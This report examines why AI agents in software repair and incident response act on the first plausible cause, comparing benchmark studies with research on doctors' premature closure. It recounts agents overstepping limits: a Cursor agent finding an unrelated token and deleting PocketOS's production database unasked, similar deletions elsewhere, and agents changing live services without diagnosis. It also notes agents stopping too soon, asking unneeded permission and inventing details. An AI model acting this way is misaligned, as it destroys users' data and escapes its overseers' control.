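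Claude Code may have known less about the service than its correct label suggests, because a diagnosis that included the bad tag would have made the rollback the obvious fix. But a rollback was also a reasonable first step for someone who knew only which service was failing. Chapman's general rule in *The fix-forward trap* (2026) is that responders should stop the harm to customers before looking for its cause.

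Other results do suggest that agents act without a diagnosis. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls, acted on 23 percent of the faults without repairing them, but it correctly located only about 8 percent of all the faults. So in at least 15 percent of cases, it changed a faulty service without having correctly identified the fault. The true share may be smaller, because the scoring gives no credit to a diagnosis that names the right cause in different words.

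Intervening can also make matters worse. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users had up to 50 percent more failed or slow requests than in a run where nobody intervened. The comparison is noisy, though. In one of those seven, the agent took only five actions in three runs, yet users still had 24 percent more failed or slow requests. Each comparison also relied on a single recording of the service without an agent, so some of the apparent harm may be ordinary variation between runs.

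Time pressure explains much of the low repair rate. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed open until the end, ReAct repaired half of them. With ten faults, it repaired 18 percent. In the full-length runs, it repaired 0.6 percent. The short runs also differed in other ways, and neither model was among the strongest available, so SRE-Marathon provides little evidence of how well a leading model would do with more time.

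### The PocketOS deletion

Accidents at real companies show the damage a wrong guess can do. Dramatic accidents are more likely to make the news, though, so coverage can't be used to estimate how common accidents are. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses.

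In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the production data. Its backups were deleted too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings.

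What the agent believed is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. A model's account of its past reasoning can be a plausible reconstruction rather than an accurate record. For this reason, The Verge's item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution. Crane's post includes the deletion command and the later explanation, but not the full trajectory, which would show what the agent had looked at.

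In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the command at once with no way to undo it. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. The magazine had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

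If the agent's explanation is accurate, this was a clear case of premature fixing. Checking which environments used the volume would have taken little effort and would have ruled out the deletion. The agent had no need to hurry, since the problem was in staging and no customer was affected until it acted. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says what caused the credential mismatch, so it isn't clear that deleting a staging volume would have solved it.

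The missing diagnosis was only part of the failure. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and a token with narrower permissions would have prevented it from doing so. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. A deletion based on a wrong guess can now be reversed, though the delay doesn't improve an agent's diagnosis.

### Other deletions

Two months earlier, on 26 February 2026, a similar misunderstanding destroyed the course platform DataTalks.Club. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what it has built. That file was still on his old computer. According to BestHub, the operator also skipped the usual review of Terraform's planned changes, and without the file Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources. Fortune (2026) reports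 that because of this setup mistake, a clean-up meant only for the duplicates deleted the production system. According to the AI Incident Database, the losses included the database, which held two and a half years of data, and its automatic snapshots, though Amazon later restored a snapshot.

The missing file had caused the duplicates, and deleting things before finding out why they existed put the real system at risk. Responsibility is harder to assign here than at PocketOS. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised Grigorev against running his new site on the same infrastructure as the old one, but he went ahead to avoid the cost and trouble of a second setup.

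Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only some of the data.

A better-known outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is weaker evidence. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that the company's Kiro agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and denies that AI was the cause. Neither account explains what the agent thought was wrong.

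### Should agents be on call?

Many companies keep an engineer on call to respond to alerts at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take over as first responders. In his scheme, an agent investigates each alert, tests several hypotheses in parallel and closes false alarms with its reasoning attached. If the fault is real, the agent fixes it or proposes a code change with the evidence for its diagnosis. It wakes an engineer only if it can't solve the problem. Tane's main argument is that companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss weak early signs of faults that an agent could investigate without disturbing anyone. He is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

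In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply to Tane, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't. Tane expects the agent to recognise its limits and call a person, but Hochstein thinks it may try several repairs first and make things worse. The engineers who eventually join would then have to untangle both the original fault and everything the agents did, and might even have to contend with agents that are still making changes.

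The outcome of a repair depends largely on whether the agent can tell when its diagnosis is too weak to act on. In SREGym, agents submitted a wrong diagnosis in 27 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the noise, and then tried to mitigate the failure. This supports Hochstein's concern, but the agents had no way to call an engineer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would have done so. Giving coding agents explicit permission to stop greatly reduced unneeded edits to working code, but it also made them slightly less likely to repair a faulty earlier patch. Agents that can page a human might similarly do so too often or too rarely.

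The two writers also have somewhat different permissions in mind. Hochstein assumes that agents can change the live system without approval, since otherwise they couldn't end an outage on their own. Tane allows some automatic fixes but emphasises proposed code changes, which an engineer can reject before they reach users. Review protects against a bad diagnosis but prolongs the outage. Tane suggests starting by giving an agent read access to one noisy alert and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This trial would test the agent's diagnoses, but not how it would act on them if permitted.

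In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude as the first responder when automated builds and tests fail, where mistakes are usually easier to reverse than in a live service. Palcuie (2026), another Anthropic engineer, is more cautious about live incidents, writing in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is excellent at searching logs but still confuses correlation with causation when looking for a root cause.

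The Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro lets an agent investigate production alarms but leaves the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, the agent had written a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, and the engineer on call only had to choose what to do next. Reads make up 96.9 percent of this agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. That approval step matters even though it would cover few calls, because the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single call.

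## Why do agents act on the first plausible cause?

Agents may settle on a cause too soon for four main reasons: they narrow their search early, trust whatever cause the bug report suggests, reason too little before acting, or have learned in training that every report calls for a change. Trust in the report has the best evidence, because researchers have added false causes to bug reports and measured the drop in successful repairs. The evidence for early narrowing comes mostly from reading trajectories, the evidence on too little reasoning is mixed, and the training explanation is still an inference.

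### Early narrowing of the search

An agent can't read a large program in full, so its first few searches largely determine which files it sees. Even if those are the wrong files, they may contain code that seems to explain the failure, and then the agent has little reason to look elsewhere.

In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. A failure in such a system often appears far from its cause. The agent received the incident report, any attached logs, and the code as it stood before the fix. It had to name the blocks of code responsible and was told not to edit anything, so the benchmark tests search and diagnosis but not early fixing.

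Three people independently marked the faulty code for each bug, using the developers' fix as a guide, and then agreed on a final set of 219 blocks. The median block is four lines long. The main score, block coverage, is the share of marked blocks that the agent's answer reaches, with a tolerance of five lines. Each agent made three attempts at every bug:

block coverage = average over all bugs of (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

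Here each c is the share of a bug's marked blocks that one attempt reached. An agent that finds one of two marked blocks in every attempt scores 50 percent on that bug.

Of the 17 combinations of model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a minimal harness did best. It found 86.1 percent of the right files but only 72.6 percent of the right blocks, and only 46.0 percent of the blocks it named matched a marked one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, with 71.8 percent block coverage.

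Clues in the bug report made a large difference. Among reports without a usable error trace, GPT-6 Astra reached 94.8 percent of the blocks when the report named the faulty function, but 65.6 percent on the 42 bugs whose reports named none of the faulty code.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for when an agent commits early to a plausible local explanation and rarely recovers. One of their examples is a fault in ZooKeeper, a service that keeps a group of servers in agreement. After a restart, one server held data that the others lacked. The bug report discussed how the servers elect a leader, so agents tended to search the folder that handles elections. The fault was outside that folder, in a shutdown function that kept old data in memory across the restart. Agents that stayed in the folder produced coherent but wrong explanations. GPT-5.3-Codex began two attempts with similar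 searches, but found the fault only in the one where it also searched for code that clears data or shuts the server down.

To see how often agents leave their starting point, the researchers counted the runs whose final diagnosis named neither of the first two source files opened. They found 26 among 124 runs, but only 9 among the 80 successful ones. The low figure for successful runs is weak evidence of tunnel vision, because an agent that opens the right file first has no wrong start to correct. The 44 failed runs are more informative. In 27 of them, the diagnosis included at least one of the first two files, which fits tunnel vision, although some of those agents may have picked the wrong lines in the right file. In the other 17, the agent moved on and was still wrong. Most of the 124 runs came from OpenCode, a harness that the main experiment paired only with two older models.

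Repeated attempts are better evidence, because the model, the bug report and the code stay the same. Three GPT-5 models each tried the 120 bugs three times, and each model varied in which source file it opened first on 27 to 32 of them. Such differences can change the diagnosis. Tencent's Hunyuan3 searched the same ZooKeeper logs in two attempts at another bug. It blamed the wrong component in the attempt where it searched for messages about elections, but found the faulty function when it searched for errors and exceptions.

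Jiang and colleagues call a bug flaky for an agent if block coverage varied by more than 20 points across the agent's three attempts. GPT-6 Astra had 14 flaky bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 had 19 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 36. For GPT-5.5, 12 of the 42 bugs with the least informative reports were flaky, compared with 2 of the 16 whose reports lacked a trace but named the faulty function.

Counting only the best of three attempts raises GPT-6 Astra's coverage from 72.6 to just 76.5 percent, and it misses most of the remaining code every time. This suggests that chance differences in the early search don't cause most of its misses. If they did, the best attempt would usually find what the others missed. The model may make the same search mistake in each attempt, or read the right code and misunderstand it.

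Other studies suggest that misunderstanding is common. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents looking for bugs in interactive software reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4 percent of runs but identified the correct root cause in only 43.8 percent. When they found the cause, they usually fixed the bug. In one run, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced a failure to merge author records in Audiobookshelf, an audiobook server, but blamed a case-sensitive lookup. The actual cause was that the program was inserting a duplicate record.

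*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined claims that agents made while working. Claims about how the code works or what a change would do were wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for claims about what the task required. Only 11.3 percent of the faulty claims referred to the wrong file, function or other object. Most described real code incorrectly, so the errors are hard to spot without tracing what the code does. A wider search wouldn't correct these mistakes, because the agent already has the relevant code.

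### How a supplied diagnosis affects the repair

SREGym's results don't show how much a correct diagnosis helps, because a hard problem can make both diagnosis and repair fail. Jiang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a small pilot on six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a diagnosis that reached all the marked blocks and one that reached none. A repair agent attempted each bug three times with each diagnosis and three times without a diagnosis, using the same model, tools and budget throughout.

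| Diagnosis supplied | Patches that edited a marked block | Patches that edited the right file | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 40.9 |
| Reached no marked blocks | 0 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 37.9 |
| Reached all marked blocks | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 31.6 |

The good diagnosis led the agent to the marked code far more often and with less work. The bad diagnosis may have been worse than no diagnosis, but the results differed by only two patches.

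Six bugs are too few for a precise estimate. One researcher judged all the patches and recorded where they changed the code, but not whether they worked. The good diagnosis also named the blocks where an edit counted as a success, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Even so, the agent edited one of those blocks in only half of the attempts where it had the good diagnosis.

### Trust in what the report says

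People who report bugs often include a guess about the cause, and an agent may treat the guess as fact. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a real example. A user reported that a function for averaging accuracy scores went wrong whenever the caller's chosen labels included label 0. The function was ignoring the caller's choice and averaging over every label. SWE-agent accepted the user's explanation and added a special case for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

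The researchers tested how common this is on SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least three of five models had already solved. They had a language model, o4-mini, write a false but professional-sounding diagnosis for each task, and added it to the bug report. They then ran SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 on the altered reports and cut each trajectory where the agent seemed ready to decide. Each tested model received the shortened trajectory and chose the next step. A judge model scored that step by whether it accepted the false cause, showed some doubt, or resisted it.

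Among models with complete results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the false cause least often, in 20.3 percent of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, in 49.3 percent. GPT-4o accepted it in 34.8 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted it in only 5.3 percent of the cases it could process, but its average score was about the same as GPT-4o's, so it probably expressed doubt more often than it found a better path.

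These models are old, and the evaluation covers only one step, so a model that accepted the false cause might have corrected itself after running a test. Each model was also given the results of a search that GPT-4.1 had carried out with the false diagnosis already in its context. On a sample from the whole benchmark, the judge agreed with human labels only about 76 percent of the time.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, measured the effect on complete runs with newer models. They used a model to write plausible but wrong suggestions, worded as opinions such as "I think the issue is in...", and added them to existing tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they first removed any guess in the original report so that the false suggestion was the only one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with the false suggestion. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that need larger changes.

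| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 53.8 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 57.5 → 48.0 |

The figure fell in nine of the ten pairs, mostly by 7 to 17 percentage points. It would have stayed about the same if the agents had checked the suggested causes before relying on them. When the researchers told the three Gemini models exactly which suggestion was false, two of them recovered most of their loss on SWE-bench Verified, so it is unlikely that the extra text was merely a distraction.

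In failed runs, agents usually accepted the false suggestion early, whereas in successful runs they either noticed the flaw at once or built up evidence against it as they worked. Many runs that began badly recovered because of tests. Even when Wu and colleagues told agents always to follow the false suggestion, the agents solved 50.2 to 60.6 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Trusting the report is often sensible, though. In DistDebug-Bench, agents did best when the report named the faulty function. Trust also can't explain why agents fail tasks when they are given no false suggestion. GPT-5.5 failed almost a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without one.

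Agents also fix on causes that nobody has suggested to them. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave six open models automated alerts from failed cloud systems, with no human guess about the cause. The models had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming a faulty component and the type of fault. From the models' reasoning, the researchers compiled a list of 16 kinds of failure, including:

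- anchoring bias, which means fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting alternatives
- failure to update belief, which means keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts
- confused provenance, which means blaming the component that shows the symptom instead of the one that caused it
- arbitrary evidence selection, which means picking out some of the evidence without a sound reason

GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 runs. Its labels agreed closely with those of two researchers on a sample of 30, with a kappa of 0.92. To relate each failure to the accuracy of the answers, Riddell and colleagues calculated a risk difference:

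RD = P(correct, given the failure) − P(correct, without the failure)

For anchoring, failure to update and arbitrary evidence selection, the difference was at least 15 percentage points in the wrong direction, and correct answers were at least 45 percent less likely. A fourth failure, getting stuck and repeating earlier reasoning, had a similar association. These are correlations, and a difficult incident could cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer. The models were also fairly weak, with 3 to 104 billion parameters.

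The study also suggests that a narrow search can explain only some of the wrong diagnoses. All the models received the alerts at the start, but in some tests they had to explore the map of the system step by step, and in others they received the whole map at once. On the simpler system, Qwen 3 (32B), the best model overall, included the correct cause among its three hypotheses in 35 percent of cases when it alternated between reasoning and exploring, and in 36 percent when it had the whole map. Asking for alternatives did not help much either. With the whole map, its first hypothesis was correct in 31 percent of cases, so the second and third added only 5 percentage points.

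### Too little reasoning

A model may settle on a cause because it doesn't think long enough to doubt it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of this in early 2026. The best-known evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at AMD and published an analysis of her team's logs. According to Claw Times, the logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) describes her main measure as the number of files Claude read for each file it changed. This number fell from 6.6 in late January to 2.0 by mid-March.

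A second measure worsened. A script flagged occasions when Claude stopped too soon, asked for permission it didn't need or disclaimed responsibility for a problem. It flagged none before 8 March and about ten a day from then until the end of the month. Laurenzo linked the decline to shorter reasoning and estimated that the depth of Claude's thinking had already dropped by about 67 percent by late February.

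Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and reposted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that a February update had hidden Claude's reasoning from users without reducing it, and that the missing text had probably distorted an analysis based on saved transcripts. But he also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 9 February, introduced adaptive thinking, which varies how long the model reasons. In early March, the default effort setting dropped from high to medium.

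On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect described by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's idleness | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
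| Instruction to write less between tool calls and in final answers | 16 April | 20 April | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

The postmortem confirms that quality fell and that two of the causes reduced the reasoning available to the model. It doesn't mention reads per edit or adaptive thinking, or state that less reasoning made Claude edit sooner. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, summarises it as showing that the harness was at fault, not the models. That summary fits the three changes, but the changes don't fully account for Laurenzo's figures. Only the lower effort setting came before mid-March, and she estimates that reasoning had already become much shallower in February.

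Her comparison has other weaknesses. Opus 4.6 was released between the January and March measurements, so unless her team kept using an older model, the figures compare different models as well as different settings. The logs come from one team doing one kind of work. The ratio can also fall because Claude makes more edits, such as to correct its own mistakes, without reading any less.

A small amount of reading also does not always mean a poor diagnosis. In DistDebug-Bench, GPT-6 Astra made an average of 9 calls per run and reached 72.6 percent of the marked blocks, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made 66 calls and reached 62.0 percent. The ratio is a poor way to compare models, though a sudden fall in it for the same model on similar work could still be a useful warning.

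In FixedBench, a more direct test, raising only the effort setting barely changed how often GPT-5.4 mini left working code alone. This suggests that more thinking alone would not stop unneeded edits, at least for this small model. The result doesn't show whether more thinking improves diagnosis of real faults, or whether removing a model's earlier reasoning does harm.

The effort setting may also be a poor guide to how much a model thinks when it matters. In another Hacker News comment, bcherny described five transcripts from a user whose requests had all used high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number or a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This is one company's reading of a few transcripts, but it shows how an agent could skip a crucial check even at a high setting.

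XYEval's results also suggest that what an agent thinks about matters more than how much work it does. Agents took almost the same number of turns with a false suggestion as without one, but solved fewer tasks. In most cases where they wrongly followed the suggestion, the judge model found that they had accepted it as fact without examining it, so the rest of their investigation was based on a false premise.

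### Training on tasks that need a change

The usual all-or-nothing reward encourages a model to edit, because on a standard repair task even a poor guess sometimes earns the reward and doing nothing never does. After many such tasks, a model could learn that every bug report needs a patch.

This would help explain why agents in FixedBench edited working code, sometimes after recognising that the bug was gone. It explains less convincingly why agents settle on the wrong cause. The same reward is given only for a patch that passes, so on hard tasks an agent that tests its first idea should get more reward than one that doesn't. In DistDebug-Bench, agents also committed early to a cause when they weren't allowed to edit and no patch would count. A habit learned from writing patches might carry over to diagnosis, but that study didn't test for it.

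Published support for the training explanation is mostly inference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents invent missing information because developers trained them on open-ended conversation, which encourages speculative answers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback rewarded models for agreeing with users. That could explain why an agent accepts a false cause, but training on human feedback is separate from training on repair tasks. Neither team trained models to test the idea.

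A controlled experiment could test this explanation by training two copies of the same model, one only on tasks that need a change and the other on a mixture that includes tasks where the code is already correct. If both copies then made unneeded edits equally often, the explanation would be wrong. None of the studies described here ran this experiment. The large effect of the abstain-or-fix prompt doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, because it could result from either of two causes. Agents may have learned a habit of editing that explicit permission to stop can override, or they may simply read a bug report as an order to change the code.

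## What does research on doctors show about premature closure?

Doctors also settle on the first plausible cause, and medical researchers have run controlled experiments to find out why. A misleading clue makes a wrong diagnosis more likely, and in one experiment the effect was much larger when the clue came early in the case than when it came late. Researchers disagree about how far faulty reasoning explains these errors. Knowing which findings distinguish similar diseases has the best trial results of any remedy, while courses that warn doctors about bias have done little to reduce errors.

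### A brain tumour treated as vasculitis

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who went to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The doctors made this their provisional diagnosis and gave him steroids and a second drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better. Later scans showed the masses growing, but the doctors kept their diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak or understand speech. A second biopsy revealed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

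Newman-Toker sees two errors here. Anchoring is locking on to striking features early and failing to adjust to later information that conflicts with the first impression. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. A related error, search satisficing, is stopping a search after finding something. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues looked for search satisficing in junior doctors treating simulated emergencies (*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, 2017). For example, they checked whether a doctor who had found one painkiller patch on a patient looked for others.

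Newman-Toker thought it was reasonable to start treatment on a provisional diagnosis, because vasculitis can cause strokes. The doctors' mistake was giving too much weight to the patient's improvement on steroids. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so he could have felt better with either disease.

Over the following months, the treating doctors also began recording the provisional diagnosis as certain, though they had no new evidence. The pathologist's doubts hadn't fully reached them. Newman-Toker suggests recording a level of certainty with every diagnosis, and pausing before further action to ask "why can't this be something else?"

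### How often is premature closure to blame?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first described anchoring. As *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains, even a random number can pull people's later estimates towards it. In medicine, the anchor is usually a relevant clue, such as a triage nurse's note, so it is harder to say how much influence is too much.

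Much of the concern about premature closure goes back to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 cases of diagnostic error from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, including 33 in which the patient died. They studied the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. In 93 cases they identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Organisational problems such as poor communication played a part in 65 percent of cases, and errors of thinking in 74 percent. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

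The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often closing early leads to an error. Prakash and colleagues reviewed 70 simulated emergencies and judged that premature closure occurred in 78.6 percent of them, yet the junior doctors reached the right diagnosis in 85.1 percent. A doctor can close early and still be right, just as an agent can guess the right patch.

Reviewers may also blame premature closure for errors caused by a lack of knowledge. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) had 88 students work through eight cases on a computer that recorded which test results they opened. The students misdiagnosed 304 of the 704 cases. The researchers attributed 10 percent of these errors to premature closure, 16 percent to lack of knowledge and 24 percent to lack of skills such as reading an X-ray. In one case, only a heart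 scan could reveal an inflamed heart muscle. A student who never opened the scan might have settled on a diagnosis too early, or might not have known the scan was needed.

Students know less than the experienced doctors in the 2005 analysis. But Braun and colleagues suspect that Graber's team also had too little information to detect gaps in the doctors' knowledge, and so mistook some of them for faulty reasoning.

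### Misleading clues early and late in a case

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues tried to observe premature closure directly by timing how long students read. They gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. For each student, four cases had a misleading finding near the beginning, four had one near the end and four had none. The cases in each group varied between students. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and students could spend as long as they liked on each.

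In one case, a heavy drinker has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. He also had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and some students might conclude that the cancer had returned. Two experts scored each answer as 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. They also recorded whether each wrong answer was one that the misleading finding suggested.

| Misleading finding | Average accuracy | Share of answers with the error it invited | Reading time per word |
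|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| Early | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

Misleading findings lowered accuracy wherever they appeared, and the difference between early and late placement was not statistically significant. Students read about 11 percent faster with an early misleading finding than with none, which would save about eight seconds on a 150-word case. Reading time with a late finding did not differ significantly from reading time with none. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that the early clue led students to accept a diagnosis and pay less attention to the rest of the case. But reading time with a late finding was halfway between the other two, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that early and late placement affect speed differently either.

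The researchers acknowledge that students might instead have read faster because of confirmation bias, skimming the remaining information for support for their first idea. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". Experienced doctors might respond differently, and these students scored only 0.27 even without a misleading finding.

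### Norman's Bayesian explanation

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that the students may have been reasoning correctly. Only the experimenters knew that the finding was misleading. To a student it was one more piece of evidence, and evidence for a disease should make that disease seem more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two diseases A and B:

final odds of A over B = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

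Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a finding if the patient has A divided by its probability if the patient has B. In its simple form, the rule assumes that the findings are independent once the disease is known. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, the misleading finding is four times as likely with B, and the other findings together are ten times as likely with A. The final odds are 10 to 4 in favour of A whether the misleading finding comes first or last, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

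Norman accepts that his account predicts no difference between early and late placement, but he considers the difference in the student data small. The rates of the invited error, 0.33 and 0.30, support that judgment.

An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with his account. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2014) tested residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. In complex cases, the residents' accuracy was 0.43 without a misleading finding, 0.36 with a late one and 0.18 with an early one. The difference between early and late was large and statistically significant, while a late finding had no significant effect compared with none. A reasoner who weighed all the evidence by Bayes' rule would have been equally accurate whether the misleading finding came early or late.

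Stopping early would explain the gap. In the invented example, someone who stops after the misleading finding favours B by 4 to 1. Someone who reads the other findings first favours A by 10 to 1, and the misleading one only reduces that lead. Stopping can be rational when reading further takes more time and effort than it is likely to be worth. An order effect therefore shows that people didn't use all the evidence equally, but to say they stopped too soon, we also have to judge whether the remaining evidence was worth the effort of reading. In these written cases, reading it would have taken only seconds.

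Other results suggest that doctors sometimes respond to information that should make no difference. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added findings that were typical of a disease but did not distinguish it from the alternatives. Such findings have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they should leave the odds of the disease unchanged, but they raised the odds that the 55 residents would diagnose it by a factor of 2.83.

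Something similar may happen in real emergency departments. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1 percent of visits, the triage note mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested 8.8 percent of this group for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, compared with 13.4 percent of the others. When they did test this group, they did so an average of 15.5 minutes later. Yet about the same share of each group, 1.2 and 1.1 percent, were diagnosed with an embolism within 30 days.

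The note therefore seems to have influenced testing without helping to predict who had a clot. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because patients whose notes mentioned heart failure tended to have more severe heart failure and may have described their symptoms differently to the doctor. The closest parallel for a coding agent is a bug report that names a cause. Such reports reduced the agents' success when the named cause was wrong.

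### Which remedies work?

If premature closure is a bad habit of thought, doctors might learn to notice and correct it. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, want medical schools to teach students about cognitive biases and show them how to monitor their own thinking. Norman sees little evidence that such teaching reduces errors. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion from earlier trials, in which courses sometimes made doctors more aware of biases but mostly did not improve their diagnoses.

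Deliberate reflection takes more work, because the doctor goes back over a case and considers what supports and what contradicts the diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* reports an experiment in which reflection raised first-year residents' average score from 2.03 to 2.31 and second-year residents' from 1.55 to 2.03. An editorial objected that the researchers had not counted the extra time reflection took. In a later study described by Patient Safety Solutions (2014), reflection helped residents but not students, perhaps because students didn't know enough to correct themselves.

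Slowing down is not enough by itself either, according to Staal, Alsma and colleagues in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. They also tried to make 117 residents favour diagnoses that come easily to mind, a tendency called availability bias. The attempt failed, so this bias may depend on the cases chosen.

In a 2020 trial, Mamede and colleagues tested whether knowledge could protect doctors from that bias. They recruited 91 residents in Brazil and trained some on diseases that cause jaundice and others on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. In a two-hour exercise, the residents worked through practice cases. For each case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, the expected findings that were missing, and the findings that best distinguished the diagnoses. They then compared their lists with experts' lists.

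A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then tested everyone on cases that resembled these diseases but had other causes. On cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents with the relevant training scored 0.40 and the others 0.24. On the remaining cases, residents with the relevant training scored 0.36 and the others 0.41, a difference that was not significant. The training helped residents avoid being misled by the case they had just seen, but it did not improve their diagnoses in general.

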